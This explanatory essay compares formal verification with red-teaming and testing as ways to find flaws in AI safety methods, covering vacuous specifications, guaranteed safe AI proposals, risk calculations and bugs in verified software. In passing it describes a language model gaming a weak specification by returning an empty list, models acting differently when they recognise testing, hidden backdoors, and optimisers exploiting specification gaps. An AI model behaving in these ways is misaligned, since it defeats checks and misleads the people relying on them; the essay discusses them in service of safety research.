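# Formal specifications and empirical testing as ways to find hidden flaws in AI safety methods

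## What do a specification, a proof and a red-team test each tell us?

An AI safety method is a procedure meant to make an AI system safe, or to check that it is. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, screening its answers with a filter, and using an oversight protocol, a set of rules by which people or weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one. Any of these can contain a hidden flaw, a defect that its designers and their usual checks have not noticed. Engineers look for such flaws mainly by writing down exactly what the method must achieve and trying to prove that it does, or by running the method and trying to break it.

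### Terms

A specification is a precise statement, usually mathematical, of what a system or method must do. For computer programs, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function's name, the types of its inputs and outputs, and the conditions the function must satisfy. Preconditions restrict the inputs, and postconditions restrict the result. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking every step, that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions.

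A proof's assumptions can be about the world, the users, the hardware or the AI system. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof of its C code. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a good initial state, that the hardware works as described, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

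The trusted base is everything a proof relies on that nobody has proved, including the specification itself, the program that checks the proof, and any unverified code. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to John Rushby's work on computer security in 1981. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) states that no proof about a real-world artifact is ever complete, because some trusted base always remains. In that project, it includes the proof checker, the processor's conformity to its official description, and an unverified linker, which joins compiled pieces of code.

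In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system or method fail. They search for inputs that cause trouble, whereas ordinary testers choose inputs with known right answers. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes attacks through a model's prompts ("jailbreaks"), its programming interface, and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Researchers can test a safety method in a similar way by building a model with a hidden backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger, and checking whether the method detects it.

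*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) offers a compact way to write the kind of claim at stake. A program $P$ is safe if no run of it ever contains a violation:

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) \iff \forall x\,\forall s\;\, \neg\,\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

Here $x$ can be read as the input and $s$ as a step in the run. A single failing pair $(x_0, s_0)$ refutes the claim. Successful runs are statistical evidence for the claim, but they prove it only if they cover every case. A proof covers every pair, but someone has to define $\mathsf{Viol}$, and the definition refers to a mathematical model of how the program executes, so a proof of safety is a proof about that model.

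### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting function with one condition, that the output is in order. For an output list $r$ of length $n$, this means $r_i \le r_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n-1$. A program that always returns the empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order. Logicians call such a condition vacuously true. The proof is correct and takes one line, and a proof checker will accept it. But anyone who gives the program the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3 will see at once that it is useless.

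The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that each value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. This is also harder to prove than that the output is sorted. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes student groups who used a program verifier on sorting code. Every group whose specifications were free of contradictions could prove that the output was sorted, but they struggled to prove the permutation property. Someone might leave it out of a specification for that reason.

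Something very close to this has happened with an AI system. Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on "vericoding", which means writing a program and its correctness proof from a formal specification. One task, in the proof language Lean, called for a function that sorts a list $l$ and removes duplicates. The specification required the result $r$ to be in order and, for every $x$,

$$x \in r \iff \big(x \in l \,\wedge\, \mathrm{count}(x, r) = 1\big).$$

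Its author presumably wanted every element of $l$ to appear exactly once. But if $r$ is empty, the left side is false for every $x$, and so is the right side, because the count is always zero. The condition therefore holds. Any ordered selection from $l$ without repeats would also pass. The model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification, and Lean accepted the proof. The task file also contained an ordinary test with the expected answer 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, which the empty list fails. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and found poor translations from another programming language in a further 15%.

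### One input in four billion

Kani's *Getting started* tutorial gives the opposite case. Kani is a verification tool for programs written in Rust. The tutorial's example function takes a 32-bit whole number, of which there are about 4.3 billion, and crashes on exactly one of them, 1,023. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of hitting it, and a million tests still have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance.

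Kani treats the input $x$ as an unknown instead of sampling values for it, and works out the conditions under which the program would crash. Here, $x$ must be at least 256, below 1,024 and above 1,022. A solver then looks for a number that meets all these constraints, which took about a thousandth of a second in this case. If there had been no such number, the search would have proved that the function never crashes. On harder programs, Kani can also run out of time or memory before it finds a crash or proves there is none.

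The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since a tester who read the code would also have tried 1,023. The programmer didn't have to write a specification because Kani checks for crashes by default. If the function had returned a wrong number for 1,023 instead of crashing, the same run would have reported success. In the sorting example, the test caught the flaw that the proof missed because the tester knew what sorting is, but nobody had written that into the specification. A proof covers all inputs but checks them only against what someone has written, while a tester tries few inputs but can judge the results by anything he or she knows.

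### Verification and validation

Systems engineers call this the difference between verification and validation. Song and colleagues define verification as checking whether a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), and validation as checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society ("did I build the right system?"). The program that returns an empty list passes verification but fails validation.

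Formal verification does only the first of these jobs. Red-teaming can do either, depending on the standard the red-teamer uses to judge failure. Red-teamers usually test a finished system, but Song and colleagues want them to attack specifications too, by searching for behaviour that would satisfy the wording but still be unacceptable.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used testing library, describes a longer chain. It runs from properties, the things that should always or never be true, to the specification, then the implementation, and finally reality. Something can go wrong between each level and the next.

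### Five places where a flaw can sit

Even when a method has a proof, flaws can remain in its implementation, specification or assumptions, in the proof checker, or in how people use the result.

Code has an implementation flaw when it does not do what the specification requires, as with the crash at 1,023. Formal verification is most effective against this kind of flaw, provided the proof covers the code that contains it.

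A specification is flawed when it permits something harmful or omits something needed, so that a system can meet it and still fail. Such flaws are common enough to worry about. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified code generation, counts 81 of its 161 entries as flawed. The omission can be small. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) built verified programs that check the answers of automated solvers, then planted errors in them to see whether verification would catch the changes (mutation testing). One planted error swapped the commands that report the verdict, so the program printed "verified" every time it rejected an answer. The altered program still passed verification because the proof covered the decision but not the printing of it. Philipp then extended the proof to the printed verdict.

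A valid proof can rest on a false assumption. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a textbook binary search that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested. The program finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly computing a midpoint, $(\mathit{low} + \mathit{high})/2$, which for ordinary whole numbers is always between the two ends. However, a 32-bit machine integer cannot exceed $2^{31}-1$, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The search therefore breaks on lists of about a billion items, a size nobody had in mind in the 1980s. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

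The proof checker is itself software, and its core, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can accept every true claim in its scope. Unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness because, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, a bug that allows a proof of one false statement allows a proof of any statement. Such bugs are rare, but Lean's developers fixed two within a week in July 2026. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a user found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The second was fixed on 28 July. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that rested entirely on this bug. A separately written checker, nanoda, did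 not have the same bug, which is a good reason to run more than one checker. However, nanoda had a different bug at the time, and a single malicious proof could exploit both.

People can take a correct proof to cover more than it does. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem is true, but a malicious 156-byte file crashes the program because the proofs did not cover the part that reads ZIP headers. A reader who hears that the program is "verified" may well conclude, wrongly, that it can safely open any ZIP file. The developers of seL4 similarly warn that users may expect behaviour from their kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

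An experiment in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) suggests that formal checks catch some kinds of error and miss others. The paper planted errors at different points in a formal model of a game and proofs about it. Two checking procedures, one written in Python and one based on Lean, each rejected all 12 invalid proofs. The Lean procedure also caught three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of the model, and a separate audit flagged six theorems that were true only vacuously. Neither procedure caught the theorems that referred to the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model, or any of the errors in the model's rules, which somebody has to find by comparing the model with the game.

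### Three things people propose to verify in AI

Proposals to "verify AI" can mean quite different things, depending on what the proof is about.

A proof may be about ordinary software around a model, such as the code that limits which files an AI agent can touch. This case is the closest to seL4, and much the same tools apply. One example of such software is a shield, which monitors an autonomous agent and intervenes to enforce a safety rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the classical shield design to handle observations that arrive late. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so if observations arrive that late, a shield designed for instant observations will misjudge the car's position by that distance.

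Others want proofs about the input-output behaviour of a neural network itself. A typical claim is that an image classifier $f$ gives the same label to every image $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image $x$:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

Model size is a serious obstacle to proof. Hatfield-Dodds argued in 2024 that even a model with a few billion weights is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. He added that proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to the real model. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

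The third object is a mathematical model of an oversight protocol. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who rewards the winner. A theorem about debate is about players and a judge whose abilities and motives a mathematician has defined, so it can be correct before anyone has trained a model to debate.

A proof about one part of a system does not cover the other parts. A flawless sandbox, a sealed environment for running an AI system, does not make the model inside it answer honestly. A guarantee about a classifier's labels does not extend to the code that loads the images. A theorem that honest debaters win does not show that training produces debaters like those in the theorem, or that the software running the debate records the judge's verdict correctly.

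## Does treating a specification as correct move the risk onto the specification?

A proof that a system meets its specification is only as good as the specification. Critics of formal verification go further and argue that the proof merely moves the risk, because people who once had to trust the system now have to trust the specification. Computer scientists were already debating this in the 1970s, and the argument has returned in the dispute over "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals for proving that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm.

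### The disputes of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail, mainly because nobody would read the proofs, which might run to 20,000 lines for a 300-line program. Mathematicians, by contrast, come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it, used it and looked for mistakes. Even then, errors can survive for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, a claim about colouring maps, stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw.

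This part of the argument is much weaker now. A small proof checker can check a proof without people having to read it, and the kernel seL4 is a real, working program with a machine-checked proof, something De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. Their remarks about specifications remain much more convincing. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by an informal step that no proof covers.

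They also pointed out that checking a program against a specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails the check, programmers change either the program or the specification to make them match. After a few rounds, both may contain the same mistake. This matters more now that a single language model can write the specification, the program and the proof.

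A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification, but not how safe the program is or what happens outside the limits it was meant for. De Millo and colleagues worried that designers would then remove their other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling errors in running programs, because verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues call this danger the "Titanic effect", meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse any failure will be.

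Readers disagreed about the paper. Pomerantz, a manager at a services company, thanked the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why he need not look for proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later note on his letter, he called some of the paper's observations excellent and its conclusions about verification wrong. He particularly disliked being asked to choose between sensible engineering without any verification and a naive faith in verification.

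Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but argued that deduction alone cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability. Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* that he had misrepresented their goal and that they had never sought an absolute guarantee.

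Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, argues that verification is certainly possible, because a one-step proof shows that any program meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a program. It also shows that someone who has not read the specification learns little from the word "verified", as with the sorting program that returned an empty list.

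### What guaranteed safe AI would prove

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply this kind of proof to what an AI system does in the world. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, and the system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. For a system $\pi$, a world model $M$ and a specification $S$, a typical guarantee would have the form

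$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\pi \text{ violates } S) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is some small number. The subscript matters because it means that the verifier calculates the probability inside the model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, other road users, the road and the weather. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, and a backup system would follow a smaller core of them when conditions go beyond the model. Without a world model, a verifier could prove things only about inputs and outputs, such as which steering commands follow from which camera images, and nothing about collisions.

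The word "guaranteed" covers a range of claims. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proven limit on the chance of failure and a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing and automated red-teaming fall in the lower half of the scale. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

They argue that testing is not enough. Red-teamers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, and attackers may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

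Another of their reasons is that test results carry over only if real use resembles the tests. If human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, a good safety record from the early years may no longer apply. An AI system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. This is a serious problem for testing, but proofs have a similar one, since a proof about a world model carries over only if the world resembles the model.

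Both sides cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. De Millo and colleagues pointed out in 1979 that nobody can logically deduce that a bridge will stand. Both are right, because theory made bridges much safer without providing a proof that any particular bridge was safe.

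### "Moved it around a bit"

Hatfield-Dodds applies the old objection to this design. He thinks its proponents haven't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't happen.

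Andrew Dickson objects that physics and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, quotes him at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified version of the world, and that even a good model needs detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not bring down the computer.

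Ammann replies that a model can be crude and still be useful, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Let $W$ be everything the real system might do, $M$ everything the model allows for, and $G$ all the behaviour that counts as safe. Then

$$W \subseteq M \ \text{ and } \ M \subseteq G \ \Rightarrow\ W \subseteq G.$$

Specialists call a model a sound overapproximation if it includes every behavior the real system can have. If every behavior in such a model is safe, the real system is safe too. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and staying below 50 degrees is safe, nobody needs to know the exact temperature or every detail of how the system started out.

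This is a good answer to Dickson's point about missing detail, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, who wants to know why anyone should believe that $W \subseteq M$. No proof can establish that, because $W$ is the world, so the evidence has to come from science and measurement. A cautious model also makes safety harder to prove, because it allows for more behaviour, all of which must be shown to be safe. A model that allowed for everything a pedestrian might do, for example, would include cases in which no car could avoid a collision.

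Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as she acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so the model is useful without being sound in her sense.

She also wants a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. Engineers already use such monitors as a sensible precaution. But a monitor is needed only because the model may be wrong, and it helps only if the error becomes visible before causing damage.

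Supporters also reply, more generally, that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least puts them in writing. If nobody can build a good enough world model, they argue, nobody can be sure by any other route that the system is safe. That is fair, but writing an assumption down makes it easier to criticise without making it more likely to be true, and threat modelling puts assumptions in writing too.

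Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system's knowledge could be spread over billions of weights that nobody can read, and the proposal needs a model that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours instead, which brings back the drawback of caution.

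### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesis machines make DNA sequences to order, so a customer might use one to make part of a dangerous virus. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and said that would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson similarly argued that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

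Omohundro has replied that he and Tegmark meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else, even if a hostile AI system places the orders. The specification is then only that the sequence is on the list, which software can check exactly.

The board now has to do the biology when it draws up the list. But it can take one sequence at a time, ask outside experts, and leave out anything doubtful, so in this case moving the problem also made it easier. The specification still has gaps, because a customer might order several permitted fragments and join them in a laboratory. A strict list would also stop researchers from making new sequences, which is often the reason for having such a machine.

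However, Dalrymple and colleagues did propose the more ambitious version that the critics had in mind. Besides mentioning machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, they propose in the same paper an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. This would need a model of how molecular structures cause disease, which Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson say is out of reach.

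Ammann suggests something in between. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a human cell. So one could model each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a human. This would be far less work than simulating a body. She wants the check to include longer sequences that someone could assemble at a laboratory bench, which deals with the problem of joined fragments.

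She accepts that the test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the larger screening system she builds on it is too hard for current technology. The test also misses some harms. It could pass a gene for a toxin, since a toxin does not have to infect anyone, or a virus that attacks only crops. Each of the three specifications makes a different trade-off between how much biology people need to know and how much harm the proof would cover.

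### How much risk does a proof remove?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a closely related problem in estimates of very rare disasters. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is unsound. If the chance of catastrophe is $r_1$ when the argument is sound and $r_2$ when it is not, the full probability $p$ is

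$$p = (1-q)\,r_1 + q\,r_2.$$

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

The same formula works for a proof about an AI system. Suppose engineers prove that the chance of a serious failure is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the specification or world model is wrong in some important way, and a 5% chance of failure if so. Then

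$$p = 0.98 \times 0.000001 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the second term. A better proof, with a limit of one in a billion, would lower the total by less than a tenth of a percent. Halving the chance of a mistake in the specification or the model would halve it.

The critics are therefore right that nearly all the remaining risk lies in the specification and the model. Whether the proof has reduced the total risk depends on how dangerous the system was before. If the unverified version would have had a 1% chance of failure, the proof has cut that to 0.1%. If the unverified version would already have had a 0.1% chance of failure, the proof has not reduced the risk.

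These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Bursuc and colleagues judged 9% of the formal specifications in their sample too weak, which suggests that 2% may be optimistic, though specifications for a benchmark of small programming tasks probably get less care than those for a power station would. With 9% instead of 2%, the total rises to about one in 220.

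The 5% is even more uncertain, and it can change with people's behaviour. If designers trust the proof so much that they remove the backup systems, a mistake in the specification becomes more likely to end in disaster, which is known as the Titanic effect. In this example, once that chance goes above 50%, the verified system is more dangerous than the unverified one.

Ord and colleagues also say an argument can fail in three ways: a wrong background theory, a wrong model of the particular problem, or a mistake in the calculations. A proof checker deals mainly with calculation mistakes, which is useful because long calculations are risky. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to show that the chance of producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000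 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated.

The flaw researchers found in the collider's safety case was in the model. The case rested partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion was right even though the argument was flawed, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk when an argument is unsound.

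In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, so the prediction would have been wrong even if they had done all the arithmetic correctly.

A second, independent argument can reduce the remaining risk. In the AI example, if a separate check of the specification and model caught nine in ten of the important mistakes, the total risk would fall to about one in 10,000.

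Dalrymple and colleagues give another formula for a world model that may go wrong over time. If the chance of an error in the model is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system with a proof of safety over $n$ steps will stay safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a one in 10,000 chance per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The formula assumes that someone knows $\varepsilon$, and it is pessimistic because it treats every error as a failure. But it helps explain why they suggest verifying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

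### When is the specification easier to get right?

A proof is most likely to reduce the risk when people can check the specification more easily than the system itself. De Millo and colleagues wrote that the specification of a standard algorithm is short and may stay the same for decades. Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, and they apply to every sorting program. But the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, and there was no short way to describe what the payroll program should do. For large systems, they wrote, the specification is often about as long as the program and may change daily. People who rely on a proof of such a system still have to trust a long document, which is now the specification instead of the program.

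Dalrymple and colleagues hope that many AI problems are more like chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts. Nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but a collision is much easier to define. However, a proof about collisions needs a world model that includes pedestrians, so some of the difficulty moves from the specification to the model.

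Another way to get a smaller specification is to prove something easier. Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced AI controller with a simple, cautious one. Engineers only have to show that, for the next step or two, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. They don't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe, because the simple one takes over when it is about to lose the ability to recover.

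Developers can also reuse a good specification. They have to repeat a set of tests for each new AI system, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many systems could be verified against the same specification with little extra work. Wider use also gives more people a reason to read the specification and complain about its mistakes. This is close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification could never have, and they recommended reusing general-purpose software for this reason. However, any mistake in a shared specification affects every system verified against it.

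"Harm" does badly on all these counts. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the world model would have to cover much of human life. People also disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs. A full statement of the rule "do no harm" would be enormous because it would have to define harm.

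Ammann agrees that the approach is not promising for chatbots. She thinks it suits systems that scientists understand well and that depend little on what individual people do, such as electricity grids and supply chains. These are worthwhile targets, but arguing that powerful AI in general needs guarantees does not show that guarantees are possible for the kinds of AI that worry people most.

### Why optimisation makes gaps matter more

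An AI system that searches for the best way to do a task under a fixed specification may find mistakes in a safety report, even if nobody intended it to. The hazards Ord and colleagues wrote about, such as asteroids and particle accelerators, involve no such search.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans that satisfy a specification is harmful, and that the harmful plans happen to be the quickest or cheapest. A system that looks for the quickest or cheapest plan will then choose a harmful one whenever it finds one. The chance of that is about 0.1% if the system considers ten plans, and above 99.99% if it considers 100,000. The risk grows as the system searches more plans, even though the specification and the share of harmful plans it allows stay the same.

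This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a simple stand-in for harm may match human judgement well in ordinary situations and still fail when a powerful system optimises against it. They conclude that specifications for such systems may have to be very accurate. The language model that returned an empty list instead of a sorted one is a small example of the problem, since an empty list is about the easiest answer that meets the specification.

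Human attackers have the same effect. Rules for designing bridges work partly because engineers want their bridges to stand. An engineer who wanted a bridge to fall could probably design one that did while following every rule. In the worked example above, we assumed that nobody was looking for the mistake when we put the chance of failure at 5%. If a capable attacker or AI system is certain to find and exploit it, that chance becomes 100%, and the total risk rises from about 0.1% to 2%.

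One partial remedy, which Dalrymple and colleagues favor, is to write specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing for a higher safety score. But it may still optimize for speed or profit while meeting the specification.

Ammann suggests asking for two proofs, one that a solution is correct and one that no other solution is. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it cannot choose a harmful solution from several that pass, or hide a message in its choice. But many practical problems have more than one acceptable solution, and for those she would settle for limiting how much the system can choose. Even a unique solution will be wrong if the specification describes the wrong problem.

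In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that a model in training has a harder time cheating a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A proof checker helps against a model that writes code to pass particular tests, but not against one that exploits a gap in the specification.

### Guaranteed safe AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024, to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

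The programme changed course in November 2025, when ARIA announced that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for it. Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million it had set aside for the team to software tools for writing and checking formal models. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continues. One first-round team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains.

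The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available, and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

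ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and does not say that world models proved too hard to build. Even so, the programme has moved towards problems better suited to proofs. Proofs work best when a system's rules are known exactly, as they are for a programming language but not for a cell or a crowd.

The thesis also accepts much of the critics' argument. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore includes work on tools that help people examine specifications, for instance by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She wants these tools to let a small human team oversee a much larger group of AI agents. That will be possible only if the specifications stay short enough for the team to read as the agents build larger systems.

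## Where were the flaws in software that had been proved correct?

Most of the flaws found in proved software were in code that no proof covered, often right next to code that one did. Several teams looked for such flaws in a compiler, three distributed systems, a group of cryptographic libraries, a zero-knowledge protocol and a compression program. If a proof only moved the risk onto the specification, they should have found most of the flaws there. They did find some specification flaws, and in the zero-knowledge protocol, mistakes in the formal model and its proofs made attacks possible.

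### Random programs and a verified compiler

A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output does what the original program specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with ten compilers without such a proof.

Yang and colleagues' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers, compared the results, and assumed a compiler was wrong if its result differed from the others. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with no defined meaning and 52 more for which a compiler may choose between several, so most of the work in building Csmith went into avoiding them. The method could also fail if most of the compilers made the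 same mistake, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 202 in the compiler LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Testing revealed six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and was unverified at the time. One bug affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert generated returned false because CompCert did not treat the comparison as signed.

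Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit on a 16-bit instruction field. As a result, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number 44,432, which is too big for that field. This specification flaw was harmless in practice because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such numbers, as CompCert's developers had relied on it to do.

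Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The middle end is the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers this part, and they found no bugs there after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence for the proof, because they had designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs. It is weaker evidence about the features that Csmith left out at the time, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

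### Eight months with three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when some crash or the network loses messages. The protocols that keep them consistent are hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months studying three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, wrote tests, and built a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly tests a system under unusual conditions. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk.

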